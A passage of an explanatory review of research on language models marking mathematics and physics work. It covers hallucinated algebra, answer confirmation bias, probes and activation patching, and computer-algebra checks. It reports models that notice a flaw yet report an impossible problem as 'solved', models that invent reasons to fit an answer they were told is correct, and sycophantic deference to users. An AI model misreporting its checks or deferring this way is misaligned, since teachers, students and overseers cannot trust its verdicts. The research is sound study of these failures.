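This leads to x = 400. The reply from o1-mini had four numbered parts. The heading of the first part mentioned an incorrect ratio, but the student had to read through a complete solution before reaching an explanation of the mistake in the third part. Hsu and colleagues say that the reply failed to explain clearly what was wrong or how to fix it. This is a little harsh, because the explanation does include adding 12 to the accepted eggs and subtracting 12 from the rejected ones.

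The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the models' feedback into eight categories, then reviewed its decisions. One category was for feedback that closely matched the teacher's, and the others were for redundant detail, imprecise wording, missing steps, calculation errors, misjudged answers, errors located in the wrong place and misunderstandings of the student's approach. Few comments from any model matched the teacher's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B often made calculation errors (hallucinated algebra) or left out steps needed to support their claims. o1-mini made fewer errors but wrote too much.

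### Expecting the wrong answer

The Imperial researchers found that feedback was often too long or partly wrong when they asked a model for it directly, but they don't give a rate. In their main method, the model writes a mark scheme and then uses it to comment on the student's work. On five awkward questions meant to find the system's limits, GPT-4.1 gave poor feedback every time, while o4-mini and GPT-5 each gave good feedback twice. When o4-mini commented on model solutions from a first-year course, most of its feedback was right.

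One awkward question asked for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. GPT-4.1 criticised a correct proof and advised the student to use the infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. The only such prime is 3, because every number of that form is a multiple of 3.

Another question shows how a model's own wrong answer can mislead it in both directions. RSA encryption uses a public number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a private key d. The question was how much of d an eavesdropper can learn from N and the SHA-256 hash of the first 1,000 binary digits of d. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the digits but practically impossible to reverse.

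About half. The key satisfies

d = (1 + k(N − p − q + 1)) / e

where e is the public number 65,537 and k is an unknown whole number smaller than e. Since p + q is tiny compared with N, replacing the inner bracket with N gives roughly the first half of the digits of d for any guess at k. The eavesdropper can try all 65,536 or so values of k, hash the first 1,000 digits each time and see which hash matches. There is no need to reverse the hash.

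The researchers first submitted a wrong answer, that the eavesdropper learns nothing because hashes can't be reversed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 accepted it, and o4-mini's only criticism was that it lacked a numerical limit. The researchers then submitted the correct method, written in German, for a nearly identical question. All three models rejected it because they expected the wrong answer.

The models gave plenty of reasons, which make their mistake visible. GPT-4.1 wrote that there were only about 2¹⁶ values of k, but that the eavesdropper couldn't check all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of digits. A reader can see that the eavesdropper needs to check only the 2¹⁶ candidates. If the feedback had been only "incorrect method", the reader would have had no argument to refute.

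It may also matter whether the model first reasons about the problem or about the student's work. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* reports that GPT-5 did very well on four of the five awkward questions with another method, which analyses the student's answer carefully before writing feedback. But the same method did poorly in one of the main tests on 65 ordinary solutions. In that test, five models inferred grades from GPT-5's feedback, and the correlation between each model's grades and human grades ranged from 0.04 to 0.55.

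### Noticing a fault and reporting none

A model can also write down the right objection and then give a verdict that ignores it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had one valid problem and one that a single changed value or assumption made physically impossible. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". This verdict plays the same role as a mark, although the models were solving problems rather than marking students' work.

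One pair involved a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm. Four models responded in four different ways:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".
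- Claude Sonnet 5 considered the gauge reading and wrongly took it as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the reading without questioning it.

A program that reads only the status would treat the last three replies alike. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, all recent Claude models, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of their 90 replies. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected problem. In five of those 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer that software would read. AI raters classified the replies, and no human expert checked their labels. Numerical checks did support the finding about corrected problems.

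Yang and Wang later replaced the status option "cannot solve" with "flawed" for four models and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws. Each model attempted 30 pairs in both formats, except Sonnet 5, for which the table covers 16.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original format | Rejected, new format | Valid problems solved, original format | Solved, new format |
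|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

The new format greatly increased rejections in three of the models, but three also solved fewer valid problems. Opus 5 had rejected between 23 and 29 impossible problems in earlier runs with the original format, so its improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. The experiment also can't separate the effect of asking for a reason from that of offering the word "flawed". The results suggest that a marking form with only "correct" and "incorrect" may hide errors the model has detected, and that adding a box for the error could change the verdicts as well as the comments.

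### What the text of a comment can prove

When a chatbot writes "correct expansion" beside x² + 9, it may not have checked the step, or it may have checked it without showing how. If it does give a reason, that reason may not have influenced the verdict.

A model may have checked a step even if its feedback gives no reason. Even a false comment shows only that no sound check determined the verdict, since the model may have checked badly, as Sonnet 5 did with the gauge. A hidden check is easier to establish when the student has made a mistake. If the comment mentions a missing 6x, the model must have worked that out somehow. On a correct line, the model may write "correct expansion" whether it checked the line or guessed. A teacher can test this by planting an error in the line and seeing whether the comment changes.

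It is hardest to tell whether a stated reason is the real one. Contradictions are a warning sign, as when the model in the solar example derived a different total and then stated that the two were the same. But a made-up reason can also fit the verdict. To expose it, researchers have to change something the reason doesn't mention and see whether the verdict changes. The false solutions in the Durham tests could have served this purpose, but the models returned only numbers, so there were no explanations to test. If a model had given a correct answer zero only when it was given the false solution, and then attributed the zero to the student's physics, its explanation would have left out what changed the mark.

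A student can use a written reason even if the model added it after the verdict. If a chatbot defends line 2 by stating that (x + 3)² = x² + 9, the student can put x = 1 into both sides and get 16 and 10. Knowing whether the stated reason was the real one matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will mark the next script. Reasoning traces, which researchers have begun to classify, offer more evidence about this than the finished comment does.

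## Why the check fails: reasoning traces and activations

A marker can solve the problem and compare answers instead of checking the student's derivation line by line. This usually works, because right answers mostly come with sound working. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so comparing answers always fails. The paper then looks for the cause in the models' written chains of thought, or reasoning traces, and in their internal activations.

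### Right answers, faulty reasoning

The researchers took correct solutions to school word problems and harder mathematics problems and damaged each in one of four ways. Applied to a correct solution of (x + 3)² = 10x + 9, the flaws would look like this:

- **Missing premise:** the question no longer gives the right-hand side, so nobody can solve it, but the solution still uses 10x + 9.
- **Missing step:** the solution jumps from x² + 6x + 9 = 10x + 9 to x = 0 or x = 4.
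- **Shuffled steps:** the line x² = 4x comes before the expansion that leads to it.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution announces in grand language that x must be 0 or 4 because those values satisfy the equation, and does no algebra.

The two controls each had 861 solutions. One had the original sound solutions, and the other had solutions with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. The models marked each solution from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six worked examples. The examples included a shuffled solution that earned 1 and a solution with invented premises that earned 0. A mark counted as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

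All nine reasoning models did well on the controls, solving at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, giving full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and marking down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. On the faulty solutions with right answers, OpenAI's o1 was correct only 25% of the time, GPT-5 52%, DeepSeek R1 54%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and Claude Fable 5 83%. Sun and colleagues include GPT-6 Astra among the frontier models that gave full marks to between 17% and 48% of these solutions.

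A marker who looked only at final answers would score about 100% on both controls and zero on the main test. GPT-5 must therefore have done more than compare final answers, while o1 did little more than that.

The models caught most of the circular solutions. Many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions for the wrong-answer control from scratch, so their style might have revealed that they were wrong. The researchers had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions and gave them to five of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 88.8% of these, compared with 97.4% of the first set, and the other four models caught between 93.8% and 99.6% of the new solutions. Style may have helped a little, but it can't explain GPT-5's drop to 52%.

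### People miss the missing steps too

The researchers also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who each attempted three problems and marked nine solutions with the same rubric. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly marked 74.5% of the faulty solutions that had right answers, a gap of about six percentage points, compared with more than 40 for GPT-5.

This comparison favors the people in two ways. Their problems all came from the easier, school-level part of the collection, and they marked down about 17% of sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. Balanced accuracy on sound solutions and faulty ones with right answers was 79% for the people, who were not teachers, 71–74% for GPT-5 and 87–90% for Claude Fable 5.

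The people were close to chance on missing steps, so language models aren't alone in failing to object to a gap. Accepting a gap may not always be a mistake, either. In one published example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, omitting the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 gave it full marks, as would plenty of teachers.

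Shuffled steps raise a similar question, because every line of a shuffled solution can be true. The models had instructions, through a worked example, to mark such solutions down, and they didn't follow them. But for a teacher worried about false algebra, these cases matter less than a wrong line that passes as right. The headline scores combine the two flaws that a tolerant marker might excuse with two that leave the solution without a real argument.

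### The matchbox cars

One circular solution is for a problem in which Jeff has 60 matchbox cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks. If he has t trucks, then t + 2t = 60, so 3t = 60 and t = 20.

The faulty solution contains none of this algebra. It bases its answer of 20 trucks on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and the claim that 20 is the integer that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars.

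GPT-6 Astra gave the student's answer 3 out of 3. It wrote that the student's explanation was equivalent to t + 2t = 60, then added the lines 3t = 60 and t = 20. It called the named principles unnecessary but wrote that the student had also given "sufficient, correct mathematical reasoning".

The student never wrote an equation, so crediting one is hallucinated algebra. It's not the clearest example, because one sentence of the solution expresses the condition t + 2t = 60 in words, and a generous marker could read it as a check that 20 works. Astra added all of the solving itself. A clearer example is when Gemini 3 Pro credited a student with the common ratio q = 4, because that student's solution had no comparable sentence.

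### Answer confirmation

Sun and colleagues attribute these failures largely to what they call answer confirmation bias. The model works out the answer, finds it in the student's solution, and then accepts the steps that lead to it. It may overlook a flaw, or notice something odd and invent a justification for it.

They looked for this in the traces by having another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, give each trace two labels. The first recorded whether the marker solved the problem independently or followed the student's steps, and the second recorded whether it missed the flaw, explained it away or penalised it. For commercial models that don't release their full traces, the labels describe only the summaries the companies provide.

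The markers often solved the problem independently, whether or not the student's answer was right. They frequently missed the flaw or explained it away when the answer was right, but rarely explained anything away when it was wrong. Solving the problem first therefore exposes a wrong answer, but it can lead markers to overlook bad reasoning when the answer is right.

The labels are a weak point in this evidence. People labelled 100 of the traces and agreed with Haiku 73% of the time on the first label and 75% on the second. Labelling at random in the same proportions would give about 51% agreement on the first label. Haiku's instructions also defined independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the student's steps, so there was no separate category for a marker that solved the problem and then checked every line carefully.

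The published examples also show how hard the labels are to apply. When GPT-5.4 marked a shuffled solution about a 52-hour television show, it first confirmed the answer of 19 hours, then described the work as being in a "somewhat scrambled order" but having no real logical flaw. Haiku labelled this as missing the flaw, although GPT-5.4 had identified the scrambled order and excused it. The matchbox trace doesn't fit the proposed sequence either, since Haiku classified it as following the student's steps.

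The models wrote more when marking the faulty solutions that reached the right answer than when solving the problems, so they weren't simply careless. People, by contrast, spent less time marking than solving.

### Reading validity from activations

A trace may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so the researchers also used linear probes to examine activations in four open models. A linear probe predicts a yes-or-no fact, here whether the solution's reasoning is valid, from a weighted sum of a model's activations at one point. If the probe works on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

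The researchers trained a probe on sound solutions the model had passed and faulty ones it had rejected. In OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the probe reached 89% accuracy on new solutions of the same two kinds. Its accuracy fell below 50% on faulty solutions the model had passed. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

A simpler reading is that the probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict, since the verdict always matched the solution's validity in the training examples. Such a probe would classify the wrongly passed solutions as valid, because the model was about to pass them. When the researchers retrained the probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to chance, which rules out some artefacts but not the possibility that the probe predicts the verdict.

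The same doubt applies to the measurements taken during the reasoning trace. For invalid solutions that GPT-oss-20B passed, the probe's estimated probability that the solution was valid started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. This rise may show a correct judgement being overridden, or only an initially undecided model reaching a verdict.

A second probe avoids the problem because its training data included the wrongly passed solutions. It still did little better than chance on them overall. The table breaks down its results on GPT-oss-20B by type of flaw.

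| Flaw | Model rejects | Probe detects |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |

If both columns describe the same solutions, the probe must have detected at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model passed. The activations therefore carry information about the order of the steps. The model may treat the disorder as harmless, as GPT-5.4 did with the television problem, or the probe may detect the order without the model representing it as a flaw. The probe did no better than the model at detecting missing premises, which suggests that the model really had failed to detect them.

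### Swapping the answer

To test whether the answer affects the verdict, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a faulty solution it had marked correct, then on a copy with the final number increased by one. They saved the activations at the answer in the copy and inserted them into a new run on the original. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in the verdict must come from the answer. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect. For comparison, the first column shows how often it changed when they edited the number in the text instead.

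| Model | Number changed in text | Activations replaced in all layers | Replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly influences the verdict. But a solution with a wrong answer deserves to fail, so a marker that checked only the answer would also change its verdict. To show that a right answer keeps the model from noticing flaws in the reasoning, the researchers would need evidence that the model finds those flaws once the right answer is gone.

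One of their examples suggests that it may not. A circular solution correctly simplified 7a³(3a² − a) − 8a(2a − 4) to 21a⁵ − 7a⁴ − 16a² + 32a, and GPT-oss-20B passed it. After patching changed 21 to 22, the model rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong, but did not mention the circular reasoning. Removing the final answer, instead of replacing it with a wrong one, would be a cleaner test.

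In the first column, the models passed between 13% and 50% of the solutions even with the wrong number in the text. Finding the right answer on the page can't explain these passes, which is also a problem for answer confirmation. The percentages are not general false acceptance rates, because the researchers had selected solutions that each model had already passed once.

### When the marker trusts a wrong answer

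Answer confirmation could explain why a marker passes a wrong final expression only if the marker believes that expression, not if it has worked out the right one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a marker believes a wrong expression, using 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, and the errors were the models' own.

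Seven models each marked 82 solutions with wrong answers. They marked each solution twice with a supposedly correct answer in the prompt, once with the true answer and once with the solution's own wrong answer. The rate at which they reported an error was 66 percentage points lower with the wrong answer than with the true one, and 39 points lower than with no answer in the prompt. Claude Fable 5 reported errors in 83% of these solutions when given no answer and in 19% when given the solution's own wrong answer.

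Models even missed errors they could otherwise find when they were given the wrong answer. In 177 cases, a model marking without any answer had identified the first false step. The models passed 98 of those solutions when told that the solution's wrong answer was correct, and two when given the true answer.

Conversely, when the models were given a supposedly correct answer that contradicted a sound solution, they reported far more errors. Of the new reports, 83% blamed a step in the middle of the derivation, so the models were producing reasons to match the answer they had been given.

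The prompt for these models stated firmly that the answer was known to be correct, which probably influences a model more than its own calculation does. But the same effect could have led the 2024 chatbots to mark the wrong electric-field expression as correct, if they expected that expression.

Yeadon and colleagues also measured how often strong models reach a right answer through faulty reasoning when nobody has planted the flaw. This happened in 24 of the 237 solutions, but in most of these the error was in a side remark, was later repaired, or didn't affect the result. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Telling the markers the true answer didn't help them find errors in the 24, as detection changed by −8 percentage points (95% interval −20 to +3).

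### Students who are right for the wrong reason

School pupils sometimes reach the right answer by using a false rule. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied 20,964 responses from a mathematics platform, each with the pupil's explanation. About 2% combined a right answer with a misconception, and two questions accounted for 71% of these.

A pupil working out (−8) − (−5) might subtract 5 from 8, get 3, and put a minus sign in front because the numbers are negative. The result, −3, is correct. For (−5) − (−8), the same rule also gives −3, but the answer is 3. A teacher can avoid this by choosing numbers for which the common mistakes give a wrong answer.

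Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of 61 such responses, compared with 91% of misconceptions that had led to wrong answers. This gap is much smaller than GPT-5's in the test with planted flaws, perhaps because the prompt included guidance about right answers with faulty reasoning. Gemini also accepted 94% of the sound responses. Giving it more time to think slightly reduced its balanced accuracy.

Because these cases are so rare in a class, even a 6% error rate on sound work produces about four false alarms for every real misconception that Gemini caught.

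### Comparing numbers without recalculating

Research on very small models suggests a different cause, which could apply to wrong answers. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. Suppose a solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 but concludes that Jane has 13 apples. A marker can see that something is wrong without doing the sum, because 16 and 13 don't match. If the solution instead concludes that she has 16 apples, the marker has to redo the addition to find the error.

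Qwen-2.5-1.5B handled about 60% of the test pairs correctly when the numbers disagreed, but only 12% when the same wrong number appeared twice, yet all four models could do every sum.

The researchers traced the check to a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from one position in the text to another. These heads respond strongly when the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. When the researchers replaced the activations of six such heads with activations from a solution whose numbers did not match, Qwen detected many more of the repeated errors.

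They also found that the models compare the numbers too early. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the comparison happens in the middle layers, before the correct sum becomes readable in the higher ones. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen back into layer 1, detection of repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) also found that the correct result appears in late layers. They had Gemma 2 2B, another small model, add three-digit numbers, and trained probes to read the first digit of the sum from its activations. In the final layers, the probes found the correct digit over 90% of the time, even though the model answered half of the sums in the data incorrectly. In an early layer, probes could read the numbers being added but not the result, so the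 probes were probably not doing the addition themselves.

Other probes in that study predicted whether Gemma's own answer would be right, with over 90% accuracy on plain sums and about 85% on steps in word problems. But when the researchers used such a probe to choose steps for Gemma to redo, Gemma corrected at most 12% of the errors the probe had detected, so information in the activations doesn't necessarily reach the output.

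This research covers small models and simple arithmetic, so it can't establish why GPT-4 passed a wrong integral. But the pattern resembles several recorded cases. The wrong capacitor solution, the electric-field solution and the swimming-pool calculation all started wrong and then stayed consistent with that start. A marker that only checks whether the lines agree with one another will pass all three.

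A model that writes out its own calculation may avoid the problem with the layers. Once "5 + 8 = 13" is in the text, the result is available from the first layer onwards. This could partly explain why step-by-step instructions reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's marking errors in the Durham tests, although nobody has tested that explanation.

### Deciding before checking

Writing out a check helps only if it actually tests the working. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied models that mark a solution one paragraph at a time. In one case, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The correct result is x + 59, because −16 + 100 is 84 and 84 − 25 is 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the step without recalculating it and marked it correct.

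The researchers suspected that the model was already inclined to accept the step before it began the paragraph. They collected solutions that a model sometimes passed and sometimes correctly rejected. They averaged its activations at the line break before correct rejections, and separately before wrong acceptances, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the activations while the model marked new work made it stricter. With the change, Qwen3-8B calculated the 84 and gave x + 59 as the correct result.

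Qwen3-8B could therefore do the algebra but hadn't done it. The added strictness also made the models reject more of the correct steps. The researchers got better results by first using a probe to predict whether the whole solution was correct, then making the model stricter or more lenient accordingly.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to detect from Qwen2.5-3B's activations whether the model's own solution was wrong. Given one wrong and one right solution chosen at random, the probe ranked them correctly about 95% of the time. Yet the model rated its confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for right ones. Changing the activations along the direction the probe found improved the model's accuracy by at most three percentage points. A probe can therefore detect an error without providing a way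 to correct it. The signal that Zhou and colleagues found is more useful because changing it changed the marking.

### Inability and the wish to agree

Some checks fail simply because the marker can't solve the problem. This explains the RSA question, where GPT-4.1's expected answer was wrong and it rejected the right method. It may also explain the failure on the electric-field solution, at least for GPT-4, which had written that solution. It can't explain the failures on faulty solutions with right answers, because every model could solve nearly all of those problems. It also doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro gave the trigonometry script 11 marks, because Gemini had identified the false step.

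Another possibility is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) turned 501 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements. One problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asked the model to show that the difference was 40, which is wrong. GPT-5 tried to prove the false statements 28.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%.

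Inability explains part of this. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it couldn't. To show that the models were also deferring to the user, Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. They take this as clear evidence of sycophancy. It does show that the wording of the request determines what the model attempts, but a model that tries to prove whatever it is asked to prove would behave the same way. Telling the models to check the statement first reduced the problem, by 34 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1, but didn't eliminate it.

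A marking prompt normally asks whether the work is right, so it gives the model less to agree with. The wrong-answer control is evidence against sycophancy as the main cause of the failures on faulty reasoning. The models treated the task as marking a student's homework in both cases, and they readily marked down wrong answers. A general tendency to please the student should have made them lenient there too.

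Sycophancy may matter more once a student disputes the mark. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, acting as tutors, gave way to pressure from students in about 14% of test conversations.

### Training on correct mathematics

A model's training could contribute to several of these failures. Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which teaches the models to produce solutions but not necessarily to examine someone else's. Their training text also contains far more correct mathematics than consistently wrong mathematics. *MalruleLib* (2026) reports that models are much better at solving problems than at predicting the answer a student with a given misconception would reach, and suggests this imbalance as one reason.

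Such training would help explain why chatbots fill gaps in the work they mark, since a model that has mostly seen complete, correct arguments may read an incomplete argument as the complete one it resembles. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a logic solution that used two facts to draw a conclusion but left out the rule connecting them. A formal checking program rejected the step, but the language models judging it accepted it. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro supplied a student's missing algebra from the law of cosines.

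No experiment has tested this by changing a model's training and measuring how its marking changes. Sun and colleagues say their study didn't investigate training, but they note that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were much better at catching missing premises and shuffled steps, so some companies may already have found ways to improve this.

Their results for process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution, offer a more concrete clue. One such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 94% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with right answers but faulty working, and 49% of those with a missing step. Developers often create the training labels automatically. They give another model the solution up to a certain step, let it finish the problem several times, and label the step by how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can bridge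 a gap and still reach the right answer, so the step after the gap gets a good label, and training on that label teaches the process reward model to overlook the gap.

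## Checks made outside the chatbot: computer algebra, step certificates and human markers

A computer algebra system, which does algebra by fixed rules, will reject x² + 9 as the expansion of (x + 3)² within milliseconds, even when a chatbot has accepted it. SymPy is a free one that many researchers use. To compare two expressions, it can subtract one from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. It can also put numbers into both and check whether the results agree, which a teacher can do with a calculator.

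### Two expressions, tested with numbers

Suppose the reference answer is 1/(√(x + 1) + √x) and a student writes √(x + 1) − √x. The student is right, although the two expressions look different, because multiplying the top and bottom of the reference answer by √(x + 1) − √x turns the bottom into (x + 1) − x, which is 1. A marker who doesn't spot this can substitute values of x into both expressions. At x = 1 both come to 0.4142, and at x = 3 both come to 0.2679.

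Suppose the question asks for the derivative of x² sin x, which is 2x sin x + x² cos x, and the student drops the second term. At x = 1 the right answer is 2.223 and the student's is 1.683, so one substitution reveals the error. But at x = 0 both are 0, and at x = π/2 both are π, because the dropped term is zero there. People tend to try convenient values like these, so it is safer to have software pick less convenient ones at random.

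A clear mismatch at one point shows that two expressions are not equal, while agreement at several points is strong evidence, but not proof, that they are. Rounding can also make equal expressions appear different. At x = 10¹⁶, for example, ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0 for √(x + 1) − √x but 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the equivalent reference answer.

*Marking Maths, Part 2*, an undated post from the physics question website Isaac Physics, explains why the site's developers use both symbolic algebra and random substitution. SymPy treats √(x²) and x as different because it allows x to be any complex number, so it failed to match a convoluted but correct version of F/m. A "not equal" result can therefore mean either that the expressions differ or that the program couldn't simplify them. The developers added random substitution to flag possible matches for a person to review. McGinness (2025), in *Overview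 of AI Grading of Physics Olympiad Exams*, points out that no general algorithm can decide whether two expressions are equal once they include trigonometric functions and exponentiation.

Checking only for equality can also be too lenient. If a question asks for x² + 5x + 6 in factorised form, a student who copies out that expression would pass, because it equals the factorised answer. Isaac Physics added a separate check on the form of an expression for this reason.

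Equations need a different check, because an equation such as x² + 9 = 10x + 9 isn't meant to hold for every value of x. In the quadratic script, x = 4 satisfies line 1 (both sides are 49) but not line 2 (25 against 49), so the step between them changed the solutions. Substituting the student's final answers into the original equation is a weaker check, because it can miss lost solutions. A student who divides x² = 4x by x gets x = 4, which passes, but loses x = 0. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that compares the complete set of solutions, which catches such losses.

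### What an algebra system can't judge

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a checker that reads a model's working as the model writes it. The checker picks out equations, tests each by substitution in about 22–25 milliseconds, and interrupts the model when one fails. With the checker, three open models solved 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points more of a set of 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems. It was built for solving problems, but its limits would also apply to marking.

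A computer algebra system tests each equation separately, without reference to the question. It would probably have passed the electric-field solution that four chatbots praised, because the algebra was correct given GPT-4's assumption that the sideways parts cancel. Comparing that solution with the true components would have exposed the error, but someone would have to supply those components. An algebra system also cannot check whether a true line follows from the one before it or was simply asserted.

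The checker would also raise some false alarms. It skips definitions and equations whose two sides contain different symbols. But (x + 3)² = 10x + 9 has x on both sides, so the checker would test it as an identity and reject the question itself. The same checks flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only about 38% of the model's unaided answers were wrong. At least 15% of its answers must therefore have been flagged despite ending correctly. Some of those flags may have caught real slips that the model later fixed, but a teacher who deducted a mark for every flag would often be unfair.

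Notation can be misread before any algebra is checked. In an Australian physics olympiad, a student typed S/u = (0.5S/v + w) + (0.5S/v − w). In the literal reading, the w's cancel and the right-hand side is S/v. The human markers saw from the student's next line that v + w and v − w were meant to be denominators, which gives Sv/(v² − w²). An algebra system can work out the consequences of either reading but can't determine which one the student meant. It also can't correct a misreading of the page, because it works only from the transcription.

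### Letting a model read and software decide

The obvious remedy is to have a language model turn the student's answer into standard notation and an algebra program judge it. The olympiad example comes from a test of the first step. In *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave open models 200 typed responses to one question and compared the equations the models extracted with the examiners' versions.

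Two very large models achieved the best accuracy, 88%, by comparing their readings and trying again when they disagreed. The target was 96.5%, because the markers themselves found the other 3.5% of responses ambiguous. Thirty of the 200 responses were blank and needed no reading. If those were counted as correct, as they apparently were, accuracy on the other 170 was 86%.

Nine of the 24 remaining errors involved attachments that the models had not received. One response contained only the name of an image file, but both models gave its contents as v = u + wt and S = ut + ½wt², the standard equations for constant acceleration with w as the acceleration. Hallucinated algebra of this kind is especially damaging because an algebra program would award marks for the invented equations if they matched the mark scheme. Comparing the two models' outputs did not reveal the error, since both had produced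 the same plausible equations.

Baumgartner and McGinness (2025), in *The AlphaPhysics Term Rewriting System for Marking Algebraic Expressions in Physics Exams*, tested the judging stage on 1,526 typed responses to each of two questions. For one question, students had to write an equation for the conservation of energy in a collision. The expected answer was E₀ = E₁ + E₂, but many students wrote it in terms of masses and speeds, as m₁v₀² = m₁v₁² + m₂v₂². The program replaced each energy with its formula, solved for v₀ and rewrote the result in a standard form.

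The program gave every response to that question the same mark as the examiners. On the other question, which involved angles, it matched them on all but one response, a correct answer that used sin(π/2 − φ) for cos φ. The program lacked the values of sine and cosine at π/2. After the researchers added four rules of this kind, it marked every response correctly. They wrote the rules after seeing the failure, so a new examination might well need more.

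These results show only how reliable the algebra is, because the researchers ran it on the correct equations for each response rather than on a model's reading of them. Phi-4, the model small enough to run in the time available, read only 73% of the 200 responses correctly. Each question was also worth one mark, and a student earned credit for a matching equation anywhere in the response. Baumgartner and McGinness accept that this would be a poor way to mark longer working.

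Other systems give the model more control. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) includes a prompt that makes a grading model write and run a SymPy script for each calculation in an AI-written solution. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model still chooses what to calculate. If the model makes the same false assumption as the solution, the script will confirm the result. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), SymPy can accept an answer but can't reject one. When the difference between two expressions doesn't simplify to zero, three language models vote. This protects unusual correct answers like the pulley solution, but it brings back the models' own errors in the hardest cases.

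Adding tools to a language model doesn't always help. *Grading the Graders* reports that an agent with a SymPy verifier solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. Most of the variation came from how the agent split up the problems, which the verifier couldn't correct.

STACK, an established system for online mathematics tests, avoids the reading problem by having students type their answers into boxes, which the algebra system Maxima checks. *A Psychometric and Practical Comparison of Standard Moodle-Based and STACK-Based Step-by-Step Tests* (2026) found that a step-by-step STACK calculus test gave more reliable scores than a standard online test. However, a teacher has to design the rules for each question, and prescribed steps give students less freedom to choose a method.

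For proofs, *LeanTutor* (2026) uses a language model to translate each of a student's steps into Lean, a language in which software can check every inference. If Lean rejects a step, the error may be in the student's work or in the translation.

### Certifying a solution or declining to judge

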